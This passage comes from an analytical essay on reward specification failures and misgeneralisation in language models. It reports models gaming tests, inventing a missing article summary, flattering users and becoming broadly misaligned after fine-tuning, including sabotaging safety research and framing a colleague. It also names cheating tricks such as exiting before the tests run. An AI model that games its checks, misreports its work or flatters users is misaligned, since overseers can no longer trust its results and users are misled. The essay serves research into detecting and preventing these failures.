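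It also omits the size of the advantage, which matters because reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in score into a strong habit, even if no single comparison between two answers would look alarming. OpenAI hasn't said exactly how it trained these models, but the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives an idea of the scale. That method maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. If answers with goblins score higher by δ and are otherwise equal, the best policy under this rule multiplies their odds by e^(δ/β). With invented values of δ = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the odds rise 148-fold, and a word that appeared in one answer in 1,000 would appear in about 13% of them.

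### How the goblins spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers given under the Nerdy instruction. It added nothing to Δ elsewhere, so it can't directly explain a goblin in an ordinary answer. To see whether the style was spreading, OpenAI tracked such mentions during training, with and without the instruction. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. To use invented figures, they might have risen from 2% to 8% of Nerdy answers and from 0.02% to 0.08% of the others.

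We would expect a parallel rise if training on Nerdy answers changed weights that the model also uses for everything else, or if some other part of training raised both rates at once.

The released models show a less even pattern. An OpenAI chart shows that goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% for the Nerdy personality, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default, and fell for Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two finished models that differ in many ways, so they don't contradict the measurements taken during training. They suggest that the habit spread mostly to styles similar to the one OpenAI had rewarded, which makes a learned style a better explanation than a fault that affected every answer equally.

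The habit also spread through model-written answers that OpenAI reused as training examples. Some of these answers mentioned goblins, and training on them made the model more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These examples could explain why GPT-5.5, which never launched with a Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

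OpenAI doesn't say what share of the examples contained creatures, but a small share may be enough to produce a tic. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines another tic, the tendency of language models to write stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. The researchers looked for its source in OLMo 3, whose training data is public. Of the 78,958 stories used to train the model after its initial training, only about 3,053, or 3.8%, contained any of 11 unusual words associated with such stories. These had a disproportionate influence on the stories the model later wrote. A tic can evidently become more common in a model's writing than it was in the training examples, although this doesn't establish that goblins did.

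The goblin habit is best described as both a specification failure and a failure of generalisation. The Nerdy reward was faulty because it tended to favour creature words for no reason its designers would endorse, and the habit then spread beyond the condition in which that reward applied. The reward needed correcting, but the GPT-5.5 case suggests that this wasn't enough, because training examples could pass the habit on without the reward.

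Reusing answers as training examples makes the second part a little less clear. An example answer is itself a training signal, so once an ordinary answer that mentioned a goblin became an example, training did favour goblins in that situation. The same test on the same prompt could then give opposite verdicts for early and later stages of training, so an investigator has to say which stage a verdict refers to.

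The forum post *The goblins are the paperclips* similarly interprets the case as specification gaming whose effects leaked across conditions. It compares the case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a system that turns everything it can into paperclips, and argues that a narrow reward can have effects outside its intended scope without superintelligence or strategic planning. That seems right, but the post also treats the mechanism as "confirmed at frontier-model scale", which is too strong for mostly correlational evidence.

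### What the inquiry leaves open

The most important omission is a controlled retraining run with only the Nerdy reward removed. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data, so even if the goblins disappear from later models, nobody outside the company will be able to tell which change did more. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but they would have fallen whether the cause was the reward or just the instruction.

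Bogdanovici's *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists other gaps. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, margins of error or breakdown by type of task. It also didn't estimate how much of the effect came from the Nerdy instruction, the reward, the reused examples, or users who imitated the model and fed its style back to it. OpenAI itself says that a single "little goblin" could be charming, so the problem was how often the word appeared. The absolute rates therefore matter for deciding whether anything needed fixing, because the word could still be rare after a rise of 175%.

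Bogdanovici also predicts that a model that can no longer mention goblins will adopt another stylistic marker. The argument about suppressed cues in *Reward Bias Substitution* gives some support to that worry. The worry applies more to filtering words than to removing the reward, because a filter leaves in place whatever caused the words to be rewarded. However, a new reward for playfulness could produce a new tic.

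Commentators offered several other explanations, some of them before OpenAI published its own. In a thread from March 2026, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one commenter suggested that the model had over-generalised engineers' slang, since programmers sometimes call mysterious faults "gremlins". Another commenter, with 20 years in engineering, could not remember hearing the term at work. One reader of *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post written just before OpenAI's explanation, wondered whether testers had misunderstood "gremlin" and added an unnecessary instruction to Codex.

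The misunderstanding theory does not fit the measured rise in "goblin". The slang theory may well be true, but it explains where the word came from, not why its use rose. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something that a model already produces occasionally, so the model must have used the word before training rewarded it. It could have picked the word up from engineers' slang, fantasy games or internet jokes, and the reward could then have made it more frequent.

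*Goblin mode 24 hours later* also reports small experiments in which five GPT models answered each question ten times through OpenAI's API. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time. When the models were asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, with no added instructions, two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins, one from GPT-5 and one from GPT-5.1. The author took these results as evidence against an artefact of training on rewards, because such an artefact should have shown up. The author leaned towards explaining the goblins as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

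The experiments were too small to support much of that. If a model mentions goblins in one answer in 100, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. The experiments also tested the wrong thing, because the habit was putting creatures into metaphors, and naming an animal on request doesn't require a metaphor. GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" as its favourite word beginning with g and ending with n in eight runs out of ten, while GPT-5.5, the model whose goblins had alarmed its testers, never did. The suggestion about coding personas has held up better. It fits how the habit spread to styles like the Nerdy one, and OpenAI calls Codex "quite nerdy".

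### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had traced a more serious fault to its rewards. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

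OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward could favour flattery. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

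A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward puts a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while user feedback puts the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If feedback has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is

Δ = 3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2.

Moving a quarter of the weight to feedback leaves Δ at −0.75, so frankness still scores higher. A second such change raises Δ to +0.5, and frankness then scores lower. An auditor checking either change alone would have approved it, so the test has to use the total score.

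The GPT-4o case is simpler than the goblin case because the user feedback and the flattery both came from ordinary conversations, so the explanation doesn't require the behaviour to have spread from one condition to another. However, the evidence is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". It published no comparison of how its rewards scored flattering and frank answers.

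Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But their approval was close to what the new reward measured, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in this test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged flattery, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured it.

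### Looking for faults nobody has noticed

*The goblins are the paperclips* points out that the goblin habit was easy to search for because it involved a single noun. Searching for a word won't detect that a model has become slightly too confident or formats its answers a little oddly. To find faults like these, researchers have to audit a training signal without waiting for a strange output.

One approach is to search the ratings for surface features that predict which answers raters preferred. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that does this. In RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences used to test reward models, the program found length, list items and formatting marks without being told to look for them. The strongest predictor in the safety questions was an apologetic refusal. The odds of a particular verdict were 161 times as high when the answer contained one.

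That last figure doesn't prove a fault. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so wording that signals a refusal will predict good answers. The fault would be a reward model that learned to reward the apology rather than the decision to refuse. To find out, an investigator would have to compare apologetic refusals with plain ones.

A second approach compares the scorer's preferences with people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges, and found that they chose structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. On vagueness and jargon, their preferences differed from people's in more than half of cases. The paper also found imbalances between preferred and rejected answers in the reward models' training data that could have taught these biases. Comparing preferences in this way helps locate the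 fault. If people share the scorer's preference, the ratings or the instructions behind them need attention. If they don't, the scorer has learned the wrong pattern from the ratings, although for any model trained on its scores, the fault is in the reward.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) automatically proposes reasons why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then discards those that fail tests on altered answers. From just 50 pairs of answers, it identified six possible biases, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. After training on new data targeting these biases, three reward models did better on two tests of bias and kept most of their general ability. The improvement shows that at least some of the suspected biases were affecting the scores.

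An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. *UNMASK* tested 95 candidate features on the part of RewardBench2 about following precise instructions and found none that predicted the ratings. Those ratings may not depend on any surface cue, or they may depend on one that the program could not describe.

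## Checking whether the model knew what was intended

A language model can often describe the task its designers had in mind, unlike an image classifier that labels a cow on sand as a camel. When a coding model rewrites the tests that its program has to pass, for example, investigators can ask it what the user wanted or read the notes it made while working. If its answer or notes describe the intended task correctly, it is hard to argue that the model simply learned a coincidental pattern in its training data instead of the task.

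In this section, a model "knows" what its user intends if it can work that out from the information it has, and can act on it under some reasonable prompt. It need not be conscious or have beliefs in the human sense.

### Finished models that game their tasks

The Lego arm exploited its reward during training, but a finished model can also exploit the way someone scores its current task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls this deployment-time specification gaming, which is much the same as task gaming.

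Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and usually learn to do this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. The researchers placed such models in eight settings where an unwanted action would score well.

| Setting | Task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers, then share a link for rating the help | Withholding the link more often from rude customers than from friendly ones |
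| Data entry | Summarise several articles, one of which is missing | Inventing a summary of the missing article |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a new Slack assistant |
| Sales | Record the day's valid sales | Reaching the sales quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy coding | Write a program from a description, with one wrong test | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
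| Hard coding | The same, with harder problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Answer a question after hearing that a certain wrong answer will score best | Giving that wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between two actions | Choosing the unwanted action because it earns a high reward |

The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Each gamed most of the settings at least some of the time, Grok 4 most often and the two Claude models least often.

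In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article's file was empty, read the program that would check its work, and made up a summary. The program only checked that each answer was between 200 and 500 characters long, so an honest note of that length about the missing article would also have earned the full score.

Some of the other settings give weaker evidence. A conversation with a rude customer may end differently for reasons unrelated to ratings. The researchers also counted negative differences between the two kinds of customer as zero, so chance alone could produce a small positive rate.

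Reinforcement learning for reasoning made gaming more common. The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one model from before this training and one from after it. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. (A 170% rise would take a rate from 20% to 54%.) The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase came from a difference in ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to game them.

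The later models also wrote down relevant facts more often, for example that they could score well at data entry without knowing the task. This looks like growing awareness, but the earlier models may have relied on the same facts without writing them down.

Instructions that gave models a way out of an impossible task greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but the rates for the others stayed the same or rose slightly. Forbidding the particular exploit lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed the tasks anyway. In the sales setting, this reduced gaming to almost zero.

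These results suggest that the models could do the intended task once someone spelled it out, and that the original prompt may have been unclear. The ordinary sales prompt called the quota the model's "top priority" and asked it only to "avoid" discounts above 10%. A model that recorded a sale at a 21% discount may have concluded, not absurdly, that the quota came first. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that their settings may contain ambiguities, but point out that at least one model had a low rate in most of them.

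### METR's observations

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes the reward hacking in its evaluations to misalignment, on the grounds that the systems knew users did not want them to cheat and cheated anyway.

How often this happens depends heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%). *EvilGenie*'s own rate for GPT-5 on unambiguous programming tasks was 0.7%. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 103 unprompted examples from a range of models, but METR warns against treating such counts as a base rate because it found the examples by looking for suspicious words and unusual scores.

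o3 gamed the METR task in close to 100% of runs, where o1-preview had faked a fine-tuned model instead of speeding up the fine-tuning script. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small independent replication in which o3 gamed the task in all ten runs. The visible fragments of its reasoning included "Real training is unnecessary for scoring", so the model evidently distinguished the script's purpose from what the score measured.

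The experimenter first suspected that o3 had misunderstood the task, and added a sentence saying it could not just copy the reference model. Neither this nor a long rewrite of the whole prompt made a difference. The experimenter then warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, and o3 gamed only three of ten runs. In the other seven, it tried plausible ways of speeding up the training. Ten runs per prompt is a small sample, but chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.3% of the time.

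### Tasks that no model can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes much of the doubt about what the user wanted. It takes programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value, so a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one.

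The models' instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. A model can pass only by breaking these instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones in a set of 349 drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks in a set of 103 self-contained programming problems. The 54% is probably the strongest evidence that the model knew what was intended. A model faced with one wrong test might think it has misread the description, but that explanation is less likely when two tests contradict each other.

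The wording of the prompt had a large effect on the self-contained problems. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest, while o3's rate fell from above 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt asked for a program that both matched the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible. That contradiction doesn't fully explain the cheating, because both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the experimenters dropped the demand to pass the tests.

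On the larger software projects, a strict prompt helped much less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the model end the task by flagging the error for a person reduced the rate to 9%. This option also lowered o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1's.

### From stated knowledge to a verdict

The argument that these models weren't simply confused has two premises and a conclusion:

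1. The model can describe what its user intends.
2. Its action departs from that intention.
3. So the departure doesn't come from ignorance of the intention.

*ImpossibleBench* makes the second premise nearly certain, because a model can pass only by breaking an explicit instruction. The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, and whether it holds depends heavily on what counts as describing the intention.

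*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on data-modelling tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on hidden data. AI judges classed 57.1% of the final submissions as reward hacking. Another model read what the agents had written in the 681 runs on which both judges agreed, and found some awareness of the problem in 92.4% of them.

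That figure overstates what the agents knew about the user's wishes. In 33.0% of the runs, the agent discussed overfitting or generalisation only in broad terms. In another 42.7%, it identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method, as one would expect from an agent that didn't know anyone would object. Agents explicitly questioned whether the method was valid in 16.6% of the runs.

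The half of runs with an extra rule in the prompt are more informative. The rule stated that gains from leaked or duplicated data did not count and told the agent to discard and report any such result, but it lowered the overall rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Prasad and colleagues also compared 238 matched pairs of runs in which an agent had exploited the shortcut both with and without the rule. Agents expressed explicit doubts about validity in 9.7% of these runs without the rule and 26.5% with it. About 63 runs therefore fit both premises well, because the agent had been told what was intended, described its own method as questionable, and submitted it anyway.

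Even so, the conclusion also assumes that the model could use its knowledge when it acted. A model might accurately describe a user's intention in a summary without that description influencing the code it writes. The extra rule changed what agents wrote about the shortcut more than it changed what they submitted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* similarly mentions coding agents that cheat, apologise when caught, and cheat again, so whatever produces the apology evidently doesn't control the next action.

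The best reply to this objection comes from the models' behaviour. The disqualification warning did not define cheating, yet o3 mostly stopped cheating. When GPT-5 had the option of flagging contradictory tests, it still had to find them itself, and it also mostly stopped cheating. Both models must already have been able to distinguish the intended behaviour from the exploit and act on the difference.

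Questions asked after a run may also give misleading evidence of what the model knew during it. "Did you follow the user's intention?" implies that something went wrong, and a model that tends to agree with people may answer accordingly. The model can also judge its finished work much as an outside reader would, so its answer doesn't show that it made the same judgement earlier. Investigators can control for the leading question by asking it after honest runs too. If a model admits to a departure after nine of ten gamed runs but also after eight of ten honest ones, its admissions are very weak evidence. Investigators can also give a fresh copy of the model only the instructions and ask what the user wants, so that it has no solution to judge.

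Notes that a model writes while it works avoid the leading question. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* reports that agents facing an impossible task often acknowledged taking a dishonest route to avoid failing. But such notes can also make a deliberate exploit look like a misunderstanding. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make database software stop relying on outdated setting names. An altered test required the outdated name to take priority, and the model complied, justifying this as compatibility with older code. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had made it up to pass the test or had misunderstood the task.

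*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives a reason not to take such justifications at face value. GPT-5 once explained a false temperature reading by inventing a backup refrigerator. In other cases, it rationalised a covert action while recognising elsewhere in its reasoning that the action was deceptive.

The most serious objection is that a model could act on a habit rewarded in training without making any judgement about what was intended. Someone whose office has moved may drive to the old building out of habit, even though they know the new address and haven't decided to ignore it. Anthropic has given a partly similar explanation for Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code to fit particular tests, which it traced in part to rewards for doing so in training.

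If gaming is a habit of this kind, more reasoning should help a model avoid it, whereas if gaming results from the reasoning, more reasoning should increase it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by varying how much six models reasoned. All six gamed their tasks more often with high reasoning effort than with low, although the margins of error overlapped for three of them. However, the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning, which fits the habit explanation better. The answer may well differ between companies' models and between tasks. For example, with more reasoning, the Claude models recorded invalid sales less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often.

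The inference therefore rules out ignorance in the better-documented cases, but it doesn't establish that the model considered the user's intention and chose to disregard it. It also doesn't identify what went wrong in training. Finding that out would require running the counterfactual reward test on the original training tasks, which outside researchers can't access. If those tasks rewarded exploits, the behaviour is a specification failure. If the rewards were sound, high scores and satisfied users may have coincided throughout training, and the model may have learned to pursue the scores. That would be goal misgeneralisation based on a coincidental pattern, even if the model could describe every task correctly.

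## Changing the data or the specification to see what removes the behaviour

Retraining a model with one thing changed and checking whether the behaviour comes back is a stronger test than reading the model's reward records or its notes. If more varied data removes the behaviour while the scoring rule stays the same, the old data had probably left the task ambiguous. If the behaviour persists through every change of data and disappears only when the designers correct the scoring rule, the specification was at fault.

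A new random seed can change what a model learns, so experimenters should also retrain several copies without changing the data or the specification. They should check that the model can still do the task, because an agent that keeps falling into pits won't run past coins even if the cause of that behaviour remains. They should also change one thing at a time, which OpenAI did not do when it responded to ChatGPT's goblins.

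### Why the result can be unclear

New data changes which behaviours earn the most reward overall, even if nobody touches the scoring rule. In the original CoinRun levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" could both earn 10 points every time. Suppose the designers now put the coin in a random place in 2% of levels, and an agent running to the end picks up such a coin by accident 55% of the time. Running to the end then earns an average of

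0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.55 × 10 = 9.91

points, against 10 for going to the coin. The reward formula is the same, but the two rules no longer tie.

Changing the training situations does no harm in CoinRun, because the problem was that reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward. It is misleading when the reward itself was wrong. For example, removing the lagoon from CoastRunners would probably stop the boat from circling, but would not correct the score that rewarded circling. Experimenters can catch this by running the counterfactual reward test on the original situations, one at a time.

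Changing the score can also give misleading evidence, because a large enough penalty will suppress almost any behaviour, whatever caused it. If developers add a reward for consistent language and a model stops mixing languages, this doesn't prove that the earlier reward favoured mixing them.

| What removes the behaviour | How it scored in the old situations | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More varied data | No better than the intended behaviour | The data left the task ambiguous |
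| More varied data | Better than the intended behaviour | Specification failure, which the new data hides |
| Only a corrected score | Better than the intended behaviour | Specification failure |
| Neither | Either | None yet; the new data may not separate the two rules well enough |

### Monsters, trees and coins

The early experiments of this kind used small agents in simple games. In 2022, Shah and colleagues built a game called Monster Gridworld, in which an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple is worth 1 point, and the agent loses 1 point if a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields are worth no points, so the best strategy is to focus on them only while monsters remain and then switch to apples.

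The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten random seeds for each length. They dropped the best and worst seeds and tested the other eight on episodes of 200 steps. Agents trained on 25 steps often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

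The scoring rule was the same throughout. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when it needs them. Longer episodes include stretches without monsters, when an agent that hoards shields gets fewer apples. The short episodes still gave some information, since the agents in them ate some apples and never earned a point for a shield. Their behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when useful, which suggests that ambiguity is a matter of degree.

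In another of their games, the agent's own progress changed its data. The agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. By the game's formula, the chance of a new tree was about 29% with nine of the ten trees left, 9% with one left, and one in a million with none. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting faster always earned it more points, so its experience didn't distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Although the reward was correct throughout, the agent cut down nearly everything once it became good at chopping, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing. In runs where trees could not grow back from zero, the agent never recovered, so it isn't always safe to let a model gather the missing data by itself.

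Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels was enough to improve the agent's behaviour greatly, and that moving it in more levels helped further. They counted deaths and stuck agents separately, so they could tell a change of goal from a loss of skill.

The same approach worked less well in a maze, where an agent trained to find a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was placed at random within a small region around that corner, the agent still used location as a guide. It relied on location less as the region grew, but stopped only when the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent that heads for the corner loses little when the cheese is nearby, whereas a randomly placed coin can be half a level away. Retraining can therefore fail to remove a behaviour because the new data varies too little.

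Retraining also doesn't identify the rule the model had learned. CoinRun's coin had always been both at the right-hand end and next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to separate these two cues. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it was moving right rather than seeking the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

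Later work added useful checks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured how well agents achieved both the real goal and the stand-in goal, which played no part in their training. Agents that missed the real goal could still achieve the stand-in, so they hadn't simply become worse at the game. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels with relocated coins but received no reward information there, and reports that it generalised to the correct goal. This design prevents the new data from changing the rewards, but it also used a different learning algorithm, so the data wasn't the only thing that changed.

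### The same code for a different purpose

With language models, experimenters can make a subtler change by keeping every output in the training data and altering only the reason for it. The best-known example comes from research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on one narrow task. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Jan Betley and others published in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with security holes that the user had not requested and was not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

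The experiment had two controls, one of which paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what vulnerable code looks like. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching request provides a reason for the insecure code other than harmful intent by the assistant.

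The insecure code and the wider misbehaviour have different explanations. The model wrote insecure code because the training examples specified it. But no example praised a Nazi, and the teaching data had the same target outputs without the same effect, so the wider misbehaviour came from how the model generalised. The original data fitted both "write insecure code" and "be the kind of assistant that would do this to a user". The purpose stated in the teaching data made the second reading less likely.

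"Malice" may be too simple a name for what the model learned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also produced emergent misalignment by training on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers that expressed popular tastes had no such effect. Perhaps the model associates unpopular tastes with a contrary character, but this is a guess.

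The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the headline figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it under both random seeds. Both models had more than 200 billion parameters.

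The measured effect is the difference in behaviour between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. This is a good comparison because any fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat worse. When asked to finish a sentence about betrayal by a trusted person, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

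Schreiber and Goldstein found that changing the amount of training could also remove the behaviour. The models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop training when the model had at least 90% of the coding skill and showed no significant misalignment. Neither the data nor the scoring had changed, so retraining experiments that change either one need to hold the length of training fixed. Stopping early may not remove the behaviour entirely, since an early-stopped Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

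The teaching control isn't entirely clean either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that it is "a graded quantity, not a floor". The paper cites a study of open models in which teaching data caused less misalignment than the ordinary insecure code but significantly more than no fine-tuning. In the paper's own experiments, neither kind of data consistently caused more misalignment than the other.

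Some of this disagreement is about measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, write that the usual rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the threshold for a bad answer, and can reflect lost ability rather than misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Irrelevant features of the data also matter, as *An Emergent Mirage* showed with response length, so an experimenter who changes the stated purpose should keep everything else the same.

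### When a model learns to cheat

In the insecure-code experiments, people wrote the bad behaviour into the examples. Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined what happens when a model discovers bad behaviour during reinforcement learning. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the set-up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The researchers gave models knowledge of some ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained them on tasks where cheating worked. One trick is to end the program before any test runs, so that none can fail. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research.

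According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90% when they stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, and Anthropic has begun using this method to train Claude.

Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) ran an independent version that comes close to the ideal retraining test, because it varied the scoring and the stated purpose separately. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, adapted from ImpossibleBench. In one condition they closed the loopholes. In another they left them open but told the model in training that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then tested for misbehaviour in other settings, including one where the model acts as a trading assistant that can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules.

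| Training condition | Learns to cheat | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes open | Yes, nearly always by the end | Clear increase |
| Loopholes closed | No | Little |
| Loopholes open, prompt permits cheating | Yes | Little |

Closing the loopholes changed the scoring and removed the cheating, so the cheating was a specification failure. Giving the model permission to cheat left the loopholes and the cheating in place but prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. How the model generalised from cheating must therefore have depended on whether cheating was allowed. Someone who ran only the first two conditions might have blamed the faulty tests for the wider misbehaviour too.

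Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results with other open models. Most of their models learned to cheat, but wider misalignment varied a lot between models and tests. One seven-billion-parameter model framed its colleague in 65% of cases, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions from the original insecure-code study. They saw no clear benefit from permission, and the highest rates on two tests came from runs that included it. But Jose and Stastny's result is stronger evidence on this point, because they did five runs per condition, while Golechha and colleagues trained only one model per prompt.

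### Permission in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting means adding a request or permission for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, then removing it after training. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which would normally teach it both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

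They attribute this to how surprising the examples are. Language models learn by raising the probability p of each word or word-part in the training text. The standard loss for each one is −log p, which pushes up the model's internal score for it in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an English question, but 0.9 after an instruction to speak Spanish. The upward push is then proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. Because the instruction already makes the Spanish likely, training puts less pressure on the model to speak it everywhere.

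Several controls support this account. For insecure code, an instruction that described the code's flaw worked, but a similar one that didn't mention the flaw did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly, which suggests that the instruction works through what the model has already learned. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, and the researchers don't know why.

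Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the method as changing the instructions to match a flawed training signal, rather than improving the signal to match the intended task. In one experiment, every solution in the training data passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. A model whose training prompt asked for such solutions wrote correct programs more often after training than a model trained without that request.

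The method also worked on a spurious pattern. The training set was a selection of restaurant reviews in which those mentioning ambience always had a high rating and the rest always had a low one, and the test set reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the pattern. The method can therefore help whether the target outputs were bad or were correct but came from a lopsided selection, so its success doesn't distinguish a specification failure from a learned shortcut.

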